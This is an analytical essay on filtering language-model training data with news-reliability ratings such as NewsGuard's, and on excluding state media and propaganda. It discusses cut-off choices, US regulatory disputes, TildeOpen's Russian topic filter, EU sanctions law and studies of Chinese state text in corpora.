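NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It tells readers to proceed with caution on sites that score between 40 and 59, and with "maximum caution" on those below 40. It does not score satire sites or platforms that mainly host users' posts.

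A NewsGuard analyst drafts each rating and a written explanation. If the analyst thinks the site will fail a criterion, the company asks the site for comment before publishing. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the text. A site on the Toulouse blocklist gets no comparable review, and its owner may never learn why it is there. NewsGuard's process takes time, however. The company has hired about 50 analysts and aims to review every site at least once a year. That comes to about 255 websites per analyst, or about one every working day, not counting the 26,000 other sources.

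The weights are value judgments by the test in the first section. A blog would score 57.5 if its anonymous author reports honestly, mixes news with opinion, carries no advertising and has never published a correction. It would pass on false content, responsible reporting and headlines, and get the advertising points because that criterion doesn't apply. A site that fails on both false content and responsible reporting but meets every other criterion would score 60, so a filter that removes sites below 60 would drop the honest blog and keep the other site. The second case is probably rare, because a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected can also fail on corrections.

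Some criteria are harder for some outlets to meet. To meet the corrections criterion, an established site needs evidence of at least one correction a year, and a small outlet that publishes little may not have one. An outlet also loses 5 points if its journalists withhold their names for fear of reprisals. NewsGuard acknowledges this as a weakness of its system and says that an otherwise excellent site in a dangerous country will score 95.

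### Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's list

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American site whose ratings Gururangan and colleagues used, rates political leaning and factual reporting separately. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats a site as unreliable if it scores below 60 with NewsGuard, or at least 7 on Media Bias/Fact Check's ten-point factual scale. Higher scores mean more reliable on the first scale but less reliable on the second, so a developer who merges them without converting one would remove the best sites on one list and the worst on the other.

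Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They give each source a verdict such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated", rather than a score. "Deprecated" means that editors should almost never cite the source. They can also judge an outlet reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, which isn't possible with a single score for the whole site. But the editors are judging whether an encyclopedia should cite a source, and a developer might reasonably want a model to learn from text that no encyclopedia would cite.

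Wikipedia's editors and NewsGuard judge Chinese state media differently. NewsGuard gives the same score to CGTN, China's international television network, and *China Daily*, a state newspaper. Wikipedia's editors deprecated CGTN in 2020 but narrowly decided against deprecating *China Daily* in 2021, partly because they had few other usable sources on Chinese topics. They considered what they would lose by dropping the paper, which is the loss *R* in the first section's inequality, while NewsGuard's criteria only concern how an outlet behaves.

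### Four outlets and two cut-offs

The scores in the next table come from *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, a June 2026 article in the Washington Free Beacon. The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, is an interested party because NewsGuard rates it too and the two have quarrelled over its entry. The last two columns are calculations. The first reverses NewsGuard's 22-point verdict on false content, and the second also adjusts the 18-point verdict on responsible reporting to match.

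| Outlet | Score | Cut-off at 60 | Cut-off at 40 | False-content verdict reversed | Both verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *China Daily* | 44.5 | removed | kept | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Daily Wire | 49.5 | removed | kept | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 | removed | removed | 42 | 60 |
| Free Beacon | 80 | kept | kept | 58 | 40 |

A cut-off at 60 removes three of the four outlets. A cut-off at 40 removes only Newsmax, a conservative American broadcaster, and keeps *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper. No cut-off can remove *China Daily* and keep Newsmax, because Newsmax has the lower score. A developer who wanted to remove *China Daily* and keep the Daily Wire, a conservative American site, would have to set the cut-off within the five points between their scores, and that choice would be hard to justify on any other ground.

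The Chinese newspaper *China Daily* passed the false-content criterion, and the American broadcaster Newsmax failed it. If NewsGuard had decided both cases the other way, *China Daily* would have 22.5 points and Newsmax 42, so the cut-off at 40 would remove *China Daily* and keep Newsmax. Reversing the verdict on this one criterion would move each of the four outlets across one of the two cut-offs.

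The effect can be even larger, because NewsGuard lists failing on false content among the reasons for failing on responsible reporting. The outlets' scores show whether they passed the second criterion, since every weight except 22 (false content) and 18 (responsible reporting) is a multiple of 2.5. *China Daily* has 22 points for false content and 22.5 from other criteria. If 18 of those 22.5 points were for responsible reporting, no combination of the remaining criteria could supply the other 4.5, so *China Daily* must have failed on responsible reporting. By the same arithmetic, the Daily Wire passed on false content and failed on responsible reporting, and Newsmax failed both. If Newsmax gained both sets of points, it would reach 60 and survive the stricter cut-off as well. The Free Beacon passed both, and losing both would take it from 80 to 40.

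NewsGuard has reversed such a verdict before. After a senior executive at the *Daily Mail* complained, it decided that the British paper's website did not repeatedly publish false content and that its headlines were not deceptive. "We made a mistake and have changed the rating," the company wrote, according to Nieman Lab. Those two criteria are worth 32 points under the current weights. The *Daily Mail* is one of the ten largest sources in OpenWebText, so a change to its rating could add or remove far more text than changes to hundreds of small sites.

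Most sites are not so close to the line. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) looked at the scores of sites that people had linked to in tweets and found a large number at 60 or above and at 30 or below. A developer's choice between 40 and 60 makes no difference for those two groups, but it does matter for the sites in between, which include two of the four outlets in the table.

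Any cut-off also makes the result depend on the date of the ratings. Jula Lühring and colleagues studied NewsGuard's database over time and found that sorting sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy can make the measured amount of untrustworthy news vary a lot as the database changes. They advise researchers to use the full score where possible, according to *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025), a press release from Lühring's institute, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. NewsGuard used to show readers a green or red mark, with the boundary at 60, but replaced it with the exact score, as its *Note to Users* explains. A developer could also use the full score, by repeating text from high-scoring sites and sampling less from low-scoring ones, much as Olmo 3's developers did with quality scores. A disputed rating would then change how much of an outlet's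 text is used in training, without removing the outlet altogether.

Current ratings can also be wrong for a site's older pages. A site can pass NewsGuard's criterion on false content even if it published serious falsehoods in the past, as long as it has stopped and no longer features them. This is fair to the site and useful to current readers, but Common Crawl's archive still holds the old pages, and a filter that uses today's score would let them in. The filter would also exclude a newspaper's reliable older articles if its quality later collapsed, for example under a new owner.

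### The rule for unrated sites

NewsGuard operates in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. It says it has rated the news sites that account for at least 95% of online engagement with news in each country. Lühring and colleagues checked the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany by hand and found almost no gaps among sites with substantial traffic. The sites NewsGuard had missed did not lean towards either side politically.

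NewsGuard's coverage is much thinner outside the nine countries. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, found that the most-shared unrated sites included genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. A site from another country is likely to get a score if many people in the nine countries share it, or if NewsGuard's analysts notice it suddenly spreading a false story. The rated sites from Kenya or India are therefore probably not a fair sample of their countries' press.

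News-reliability ratings have gaps even in American political discussion. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) found that NewsGuard's database covered between 20% and 60% of the links that members of the US Congress posted, not counting links to social media and search engines. The share rose over the years. Some of the links it didn't cover presumably led to government pages and other sites that aren't news.

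The rule for unrated sites affects far more of the world's news than the choice of a cutoff score of 40 or 60. If the developer keeps unrated sites, the filter removes low-scoring outlets from nine rich countries and some from elsewhere, but it keeps a Nigerian hoax site. Removing unrated sites turns the ratings into an allowlist and excludes nearly all Nigerian journalism along with the hoaxes. Such an allowlist is only possible for news, because the 12,765 rated websites equal about 0.04% of the domains in a typical monthly crawl from around 2022. The developer therefore first needs a way to identify news sites.

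A programmer can choose, without noticing, whether a filter keeps or removes unrated sites. In common data-analysis software, a missing score counts as neither below 60 nor at least 60. An instruction to remove sites that score below 60 therefore keeps every unrated site, while an instruction to keep only sites that score at least 60 removes them all. The two instructions treat rated sites the same way and sound the same in a one-line description of the filter. The choice also affects satire sites and platforms, which NewsGuard does not score.

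The inequality in the first section can help a developer choose a rule for unrated sites. Suppose a third of the unrated news sites in a country are unreliable. Removing all the unrated sites is better only if keeping an unreliable site is more than twice as bad as losing a reliable one. A developer might accept that for a country whose news is plentiful in the corpus, but it is harder to accept for a country with only a handful of outlets online, where the loss of each one matters more. Microsoft tells teachers who use Search Coach, a classroom tool that displays NewsGuard's ratings, that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad and may just have a smaller audience.

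Another option is to estimate the missing scores. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) does this with graphs of news sites built from CC-News, Common Crawl's news archive, assuming that reliable sources tend to be connected to other reliable sources, and checks the estimates against NewsGuard's scores. A developer could also ask a language model to rate the sites. Either method can fill in thousands of scores cheaply, but developers can test agreement with NewsGuard only on sites it has rated. Good agreement there is weak evidence of how well the method works on other sites, such as those of the Kenyan press.

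### The charge of partisan bias

Critics accuse NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets. The Free Beacon article making this case cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. It reports that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 gave to Republicans. Another of its objections is that the most heavily weighted criterion depends on whether readers risk being misled on "important topics", a phrase the company doesn't define.

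The article also reports an error in the Free Beacon's own entry. NewsGuard had written that the outlet occasionally published false information, citing only a story about a group that helps doctors register patients to vote. The reporter found web pages that supported the story. NewsGuard removed the example, which had not affected the score, but did not concede that the story was right.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria concern practices, and that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. Fox News scores 20 points above the left-leaning channel MSNBC, the conservative Washington Examiner scores above the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller scores above the liberal Daily Kos. The company also has critics on the left, including Consortium News, a low-rated site that sued it for defamation in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025, ruling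 that the ratings were protected opinion.

Neither set of examples is strong evidence. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, accused the Free Beacon of cherry-picking when it compared Newsmax with *China Daily*, but the pairs in NewsGuard's defence are hand-picked too. They show that a conservative outlet can get a good score, but conservative outlets could still lose a few points on average. The donations are weak evidence because they don't show how anyone applied the criteria, and NewsGuard says its advisers never took part in rating. It has since dissolved the advisory board. The politics of its executives may matter more, since both chief executives review every rating.

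The two sides agree that right-leaning American outlets score lower on average but disagree about why. Lühring and colleagues examined ratings of more than 11,000 sources in the nine countries. American sites scored lowest, and right-leaning ones did especially badly. The researchers think NewsGuard is unlikely to be biased in choosing or rating conservative sites. They attribute the low scores to the many small, highly partisan sites on the American right that lack editorial practices and don't disclose who runs them.

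That explanation is plausible, but it assumes NewsGuard applies its criteria evenly. About 37.5 of the 100 points are for things an outsider can largely check, such as published corrections, a named owner and labels on advertising. The other 62.5 depend on an analyst's reading of the content. The Free Beacon, for example, lost 12.5 points because it advances a conservative perspective without disclosing it. An analyst who noticed conservative framing more readily than liberal framing would apply that criterion unevenly without making a factual error. Anyone with access to the database could compare the gap between left- and right-leaning outlets' scores on the two groups of criteria. If most of the gap came from the checkable criteria, the case against NewsGuard would be much weaker.

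Comparing NewsGuard with other raters offers a partial check on its judgments. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlate strongly. NewsGuard's ratings do not stand out from the rest, as an eccentric rater's would. But experts in the same profession may overlook the same things. A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases, because all raters place a news agency above a hoax site, even if they disagree about outlets such as the Daily Wire.

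In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, Mosleh and colleagues addressed the possibility of a shared bias. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election and found that conservative users shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did. This was still true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did.

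This is the best evidence against the idea that liberal experts invented the gap, but it concerns what people share, so it can't show that NewsGuard's score for any particular outlet is fair or that the gap in its ratings is the right size. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a politically neutral rule against low-quality news on social media will still affect one side more, and the same applies to training data. A developer who removes American sites below 60 should therefore expect to lose more right-leaning than left-leaning outlets, even if every score is fair. Whether to accept that skew or offset it with more text from high-scoring conservative outlets is a separate value judgment.

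The critics have a stronger case on Chinese state media. Skibinski told the Free Beacon that NewsGuard calls a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it. The company acknowledges that *China Daily* has published misleading content, including denials of human rights violations against the Uyghurs, but judged that it did so too rarely to fail. Skibinski conceded that, because China controls information, the paper may publish falsehoods that nobody can prove false. He considers this approach better than guessing. That may be true for a rating, but when the rating is used as a filter, a government can improve its own newspaper's score by suppressing evidence. Gene Hamilton, head of the conservative group America First Legal, told the Free Beacon that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets. A pipeline that keeps unrated sites would then keep *China Daily*.

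### What AI companies use

NewsGuard doesn't disclose its clients, so it is hard to find out who uses the ratings. It says AI companies license its data, but Skibinski told the Free Beacon that they "do not license our data about domestic news sites" and that they used its data only through FailSafe for AI, a product that covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. He added that they would be welcome to license the rest. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't use NewsGuard's data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not answer.

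These statements are compatible and narrower than they may sound. Microsoft's answer was about training, but the company has shown the ratings to pupils in Search Coach. A company could also use the ratings to choose which sources a chatbot cites, or to test its answers, without training on them.

There is no public evidence that any developer has removed American news sites from pretraining data because of their NewsGuard scores. The four outlets in the table illustrate what such a filter would do. If Skibinski is right, AI companies have not bought the part of the database that contains the politically disputed ratings.

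### Pressure from the US government

Companies also have political reasons to avoid NewsGuard. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, which all develop AI models, and accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" with technology companies. According to NewsGuard's complaint, Senator Ted Cruz later pressed Microsoft to renounce its support for NewsGuard.

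The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, has taken the most forceful action. In May 2025 it ordered NewsGuard to hand over nearly all its records since 2018, including its customers' names. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to silence conservative media.

A month later, the FTC required two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to agree not to bar advertising on political grounds as a condition of their merger (Axios, *FTC approves Omnicom, IPG merger*, 2025). Newsmax complained that the draft would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard, since NewsGuard doesn't rate sites by their politics. The final order, from September 2025, also covers services that judge the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which is what reliability raters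 do.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026, saying the FTC was retaliating against it for protected speech. It said its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from advertising services, and that a long-standing client had decided not to renew. The FTC denies retaliation. In its order rejecting NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand for records, the FTC assumed for the sake of argument that some of the company's work is protected speech, but held that NewsGuard had not proved the other elements of its claim. The agency says it is investigating collusion in advertising, and it accused NewsGuard of misrepresenting Ferguson's remarks, according to Foretek (2026), *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*.

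In April 2026 the FTC and a group of states reached settlements with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the agencies may not use judgments like NewsGuard's to direct advertisers' money unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), a hostile commentary, slightly overstates these terms by describing them as agreements not to use NewsGuard. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court it no longer needed them.

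The trial judge, Dabney Friedrich, refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. At the hearing on October 6, 2026, the appeals judges asked its lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December.

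None of these orders binds AI developers. They matter to developers mainly because they threaten the income a rater uses to pay its analysts, and a filter that depends on those analysts' yearly reviews goes out of date if the reviews stop. The orders also show which ratings the government is likely to regard as political.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement dealing directly with AI. The agency warns in its announcement, FTC (2026), that companies may deceive consumers, and so break the law, if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The announcement doesn't mention the selection of training data.

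The FTC statement's reasoning could still apply indirectly to data selection. Its example is a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Removing outlets from a corpus is one way to influence what a model learns. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, notes that the theory covers what companies claim about their models, and that a company may build a model with a political slant if it doesn't claim otherwise. However, the FTC infers a promise of unbiased answers from the way companies promote AI in general.

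For a filter based on news ratings, the FTC would therefore have to show that the developer had an ideological aim, that the filter distorted the model's answers, and that the developer hid this from consumers who expected neutrality. A developer who uses the ratings to make answers more accurate would deny having an ideological aim, although Ferguson has said that NewsGuard steers advertising in a partisan way and might view a filter built on its scores the same way. To show distortion, the FTC would need evidence that removing the outlets changed the answers at all. A developer could respond to the claim of concealment by pointing to published documentation of the filter. But the proposed statement requires a disclosure "adequate to shift consumer expectations", and a cut-off disclosed only in a technical report might not be enough.

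## Excluding state media and propaganda sites

NewsGuard rates outlets by their conduct. A developer who wants to keep government propaganda out of a corpus can instead filter outlets by who controls them. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter in detail. The Latvian company Tilde used it to prepare training data for an open model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. As far as the researchers know, nobody had filtered propaganda this way before when training a language model.

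### What TildeOpen's developers removed

The team began with web addresses. They looked at the 300 most frequent sites in each language, then removed documents with the help of public blocklists and lists of their own. For propaganda, these lists covered three groups of sites:

- Russian state outlets under EU sanctions;
- sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted;
- the Pravda network, more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024.

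The team still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what was left, so they added a second filter for Russian alone. A program sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics, and the team removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This cut about 5% of the Russian documents. If they were of average length, that is about 4 billion tokens, more than the corpus has in Macedonian.

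In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine is a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and restrictions on what the state calls LGBT propaganda leave little room for any view but the state's. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian text on these subjects is therefore one-sided, and that a model trained on it would learn the state's position. They did not filter these topics in the other languages, whose writers can disagree in public.

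### Why the topic filter also removes dissent

The sorting method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a list of words with probabilities:

$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{200}P(w\mid k)\,P(k\mid d)$$

Here *P(k|d)* is topic *k*'s share of document *d*, and *P(w|k)* is the probability that a word drawn from topic *k* is *w*. The program estimates both from which words tend to occur in the same documents. It ignores word order, and people who use this method usually discard common words such as "never" first, which makes "the army shelled the hospital" and "the army never shelled the hospital" identical to the program.

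A state news agency's report on the siege of Mariupol therefore tends to land in the same topic as an investigation of the siege by Meduza, a Russian news site that works in exile from Latvia, because both mention the same places, weapons and officials. The wording differs somewhat, since Russian state outlets call the war a "special military operation", and with 200 topics, some may lean towards one side. But the team chose topics by subject, and a topic with "war" among its keywords could even contain more writing by critics than one without it.

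The argument from Russian law only partly supports the filter. If the state suppresses independent Russian text on the war, most of what remains is propaganda, and removing all of it is probably the better choice under the inequality in the first section. For example, if nine in ten documents on a topic repeat the state's line, removing the whole topic is better unless losing an independent document is more than nine times as bad as keeping a propagandistic one. But suppression also makes each independent document more valuable, because there are few others to replace it. Someone who asks about the war in Russian may need those documents more than anything else in the Russian data.

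The effect on LGBT text is odder. Russian law has already driven LGBT-friendly pages off sites inside Russia. The filter removes the hostile pages along with any remaining friendly ones, such as advice for gay teenagers by Russian speakers in Riga or Berlin. The history topics presumably include Stalin's purges and perhaps medieval Novgorod.

The team could have filtered less broadly by exempting a list of independent Russian outlets from the topic filter, or by trying to separate pages that discuss the war from pages that promote it. Mendu and colleagues try to make the same distinction for harmful text, with mixed success.

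Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose "societal and cultural nuances", for example from forums, and warn that the finished model may still produce Russian propaganda. They did not test for political bias, toxicity or fairness between languages, and say that training comparison models would have taken too much computing power. It is therefore unknown whether the filter improved the model's Russian answers about Ukraine, worsened them or made them vaguer.

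They explain that most bias benchmarks are in English and test for American stereotypes, so they reveal little about bias in Latvian or Estonian. That is a fair reason for not testing stereotypes, but a weaker one for not testing propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, including questions about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English. A developer could train two small models, one with the removed topics and one without, and compare their answers.

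### Whether sanctions law covers training data

Bergmanis and colleagues write that removing the listed domains was "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". If so, governments made the value judgment and the developers only carried it out. However, the rules do not fully support the claim that removal was legally required.

The ban, in Article 2f of the EU's Regulation 833/2014, forbids "operators" to broadcast any content from the outlets on an attached list, or to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to its broadcast. The list has grown since 2022. *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, a page by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, records eight additions in February 2025.

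Two documents from July 2026 explain what the ban covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) concerns a German blog that showed videos from RT's German channel and was funded by donations. The judges read "operator" as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making such content available or transmitting it to the public, whether or not the activity is a business. The European Commission's guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), defines broadcasting as distributing content to an audience by any means. Under this guidance, the ban also covers search engines, hosting companies and caching services.

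A developer who trains on an RT article copies it to a server and uses it to adjust the model's parameters. This doesn't deliver the article to an audience, so on an ordinary reading the developer has neither broadcast it nor helped anyone else broadcast it. The Commission's guidance doesn't mention AI training. The case for a duty to exclude RT's articles would be stronger if the model later reproduced them for its users, but Bergmanis and colleagues tested whether their model reproduced its training data and found that it rarely did. They gave the model the first halves of 965 training documents, and it seldom continued with the real second halves. Of the 51 closest matches, 36 were translations or program code.

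The ban more plausibly covers other activities, such as publishing a corpus that contains RT's articles, which arguably makes them available to the public. A chatbot with web access can also fetch those articles, even if its training data contains nothing from RT. When Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts from sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider. Caution about training data may still be sensible, given how broadly the judges read the ban, but it looks like a choice made with the law in mind.

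The claim is weaker still for the other two groups of sites. Bergmanis and colleagues call the Latvian regulator's decisions binding across the EU, but the European Audiovisual Observatory described a national measure when it reported in 2022 that Latvia had banned access to 71 websites "in the country". Bergmanis and colleagues also count the Pravda network among the domains under EU sanctions, but the two regulations they cite date from 2022, two years before VIGINUM exposed the network. The Commission extends the ban to new domains that a listed outlet effectively runs or controls, so the network's status could depend on who runs or controls it.

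A developer who accepts the duty still has to turn it into a source blocklist, because the EU's list names organisations, not web addresses. For addresses, the Commission points to lists kept by national regulators, including those of Lithuania, Austria and Estonia, which it describes as indicative and non-exhaustive. It advises blocking all subdomains of a blocked domain, which amounts to matching by registrable domain. *Holding the line*, an audit of the ban by the think tank ISD, describes how RT evades it with mirror sites and with domains that republish its content under other names, so a list copied in 2024 would miss the mirrors that appeared in 2025.

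### How much state media there is

To find out how much text such lists could remove, Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that classifies state and public media by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They matched 1,183 of these outlets' web addresses against FineWeb for English and FineWeb2 for other languages, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries. They then grouped the outlets as "independent", such as the BBC, or "controlled", such as RT.

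Among state-media pages in English crawls, the reported share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media make up a fraction of one per cent of all pages, so controlled outlets still account for less than one per cent of the total.

| English FineWeb | 2013 | December 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media's share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages | 39% | 61% | 93% |
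| Controlled outlets' share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.37% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets' share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets are only slightly more common in the 2025 crawl than in the 2013 one, and about half as common as in late 2016, but independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. A developer who respects opt-outs therefore loses the BBC but keeps outlets that governments control and want people to read.

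The result also depends on which year's labels are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The controlled group has roughly 9 million American pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million, and most of them come from that agency. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%. A developer who used the 2025 labels as a blocklist would remove RT's archive and also Voice of America's, including articles published when the same database listed it as independent.

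### What blocking would leave in small languages

State media supply a far larger share of the text in some languages than in English. The last column of this table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Controlled share of those | Controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
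| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The Uyghur figure covers state media as a whole, not just the Chinese government's share. State Media Monitor has no label for the outlets behind 41.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, and it labels none of the rest independent. The outlets it labels controlled may include Radio Free Asia, which has long reported in Uyghur on the detention camps in Xinjiang. Blocking every controlled outlet could therefore remove both the Chinese government's account of the camps and one of the few detailed accounts that contradict it.

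The block would leave about 149,000 of the 166,000 Uyghur pages, or 136,000 if the developer blocked all state media. But web text in small languages is often poor, as Li and colleagues point out, and a state newspaper at least employs editors. A model trained without the newspaper may be less biased about Xinjiang but worse at Uyghur grammar. Nobody has measured that trade-off. A developer could limit the damage by dropping a state outlet's political articles and keeping its football reports and recipes, or by training on the outlet's text less often.

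For Scottish Gaelic and Hausa, a rule against all state media would clearly do harm, since nearly all the state-media pages in those languages come from independent broadcasters. TildeOpen's topic filter is much wider than any list of state outlets, as the Russian row shows. The state media that Li and colleagues identified make up 1.0% of Russian pages in FineWeb2, while the topic filter removed about 5% of what was left after the domain lists had run. The corpora differ, though FineWeb2 is one of TildeOpen's sources. Most of the removed documents must have come from sites other than state outlets.

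TildeOpen also covers Hungarian, Turkish and Serbian. By the same labels, controlled outlets supply about 3% of the Hungarian and Turkish pages in FineWeb2 and 5% to 7% of the Serbian ones, all well above the Russian share. The developers applied no topic filter to these languages. They could defend this choice by saying that Hungarians can contradict their state broadcaster without going to prison, and that none of these governments has invaded Ukraine. Both are good reasons, but they are judgments about countries, and an analyst who cared most about press freedom in Turkey would have chosen different languages to filter.

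### Propaganda on unlisted sites

In Chinese training data, the small share of pages from state outlets understates the amount of state-written text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for this text wherever it appeared in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. They looked for documents that shared long sequences of words with any of 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, or with any of 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

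In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the dataset, about 41 times as many as come from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains. The rest were on other sites that had copied or quoted the text. A complete blocklist of those domains would remove 0.2% of the Chinese documents (12% of 1.64%) and leave 1.4% that repeat the state's wording. Li and colleagues' figure for state media in Chinese is also 0.2%, although they used a different corpus and definition. A website list thus misses about seven eighths of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues identified, and they consider their count too low. Searching for shared wording finds more of it, but also matches pages where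 a critic quotes a government statement at length to refute it.

Training on such text can change a model's answers. In one of their six studies, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on three sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When the researchers asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

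This is good evidence that scripted text can shift a model's answers. It doesn't show how far the 1.64% has shifted commercial models, which are trained on it alongside trillions of other tokens and then fine-tuned much more. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Given the first ten words, several of them could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, so their training data probably included those phrases. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their choices split about evenly.

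Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models were also more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and ordinary patriotism could explain some of it. In the Llama experiment, the random web pages also had an effect. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six studies together.

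### Text that censors deleted

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, examine a broader category they call sanitized content, which is what remains online after the state deletes or alters material and writers censor themselves. They searched Common Crawl for 326 domains that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325. This shows that the crawler reaches these sites, but not how much it collects from them.

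Their main test compared answers in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, with answers in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question can be written in either script with the same words and grammar, which avoids the translation problems of comparing Chinese with English. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described festivals and handicrafts and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

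The researchers report evidence of censorship bias in all seven Western models they tested, but their measures give conflicting results. A classifier trained to recognise sanitized text, with 91% accuracy, flagged more of the simplified Chinese answers than the traditional ones from GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. It also found a significant difference in Llama's answers to the control questions, which makes the Llama result weaker evidence of censorship. For the two Claude models, it flagged almost none of the simplified answers but many of the traditional ones. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the two scripts also differ in their cultural context and amount of training text, so they can't attribute every difference to censorship.

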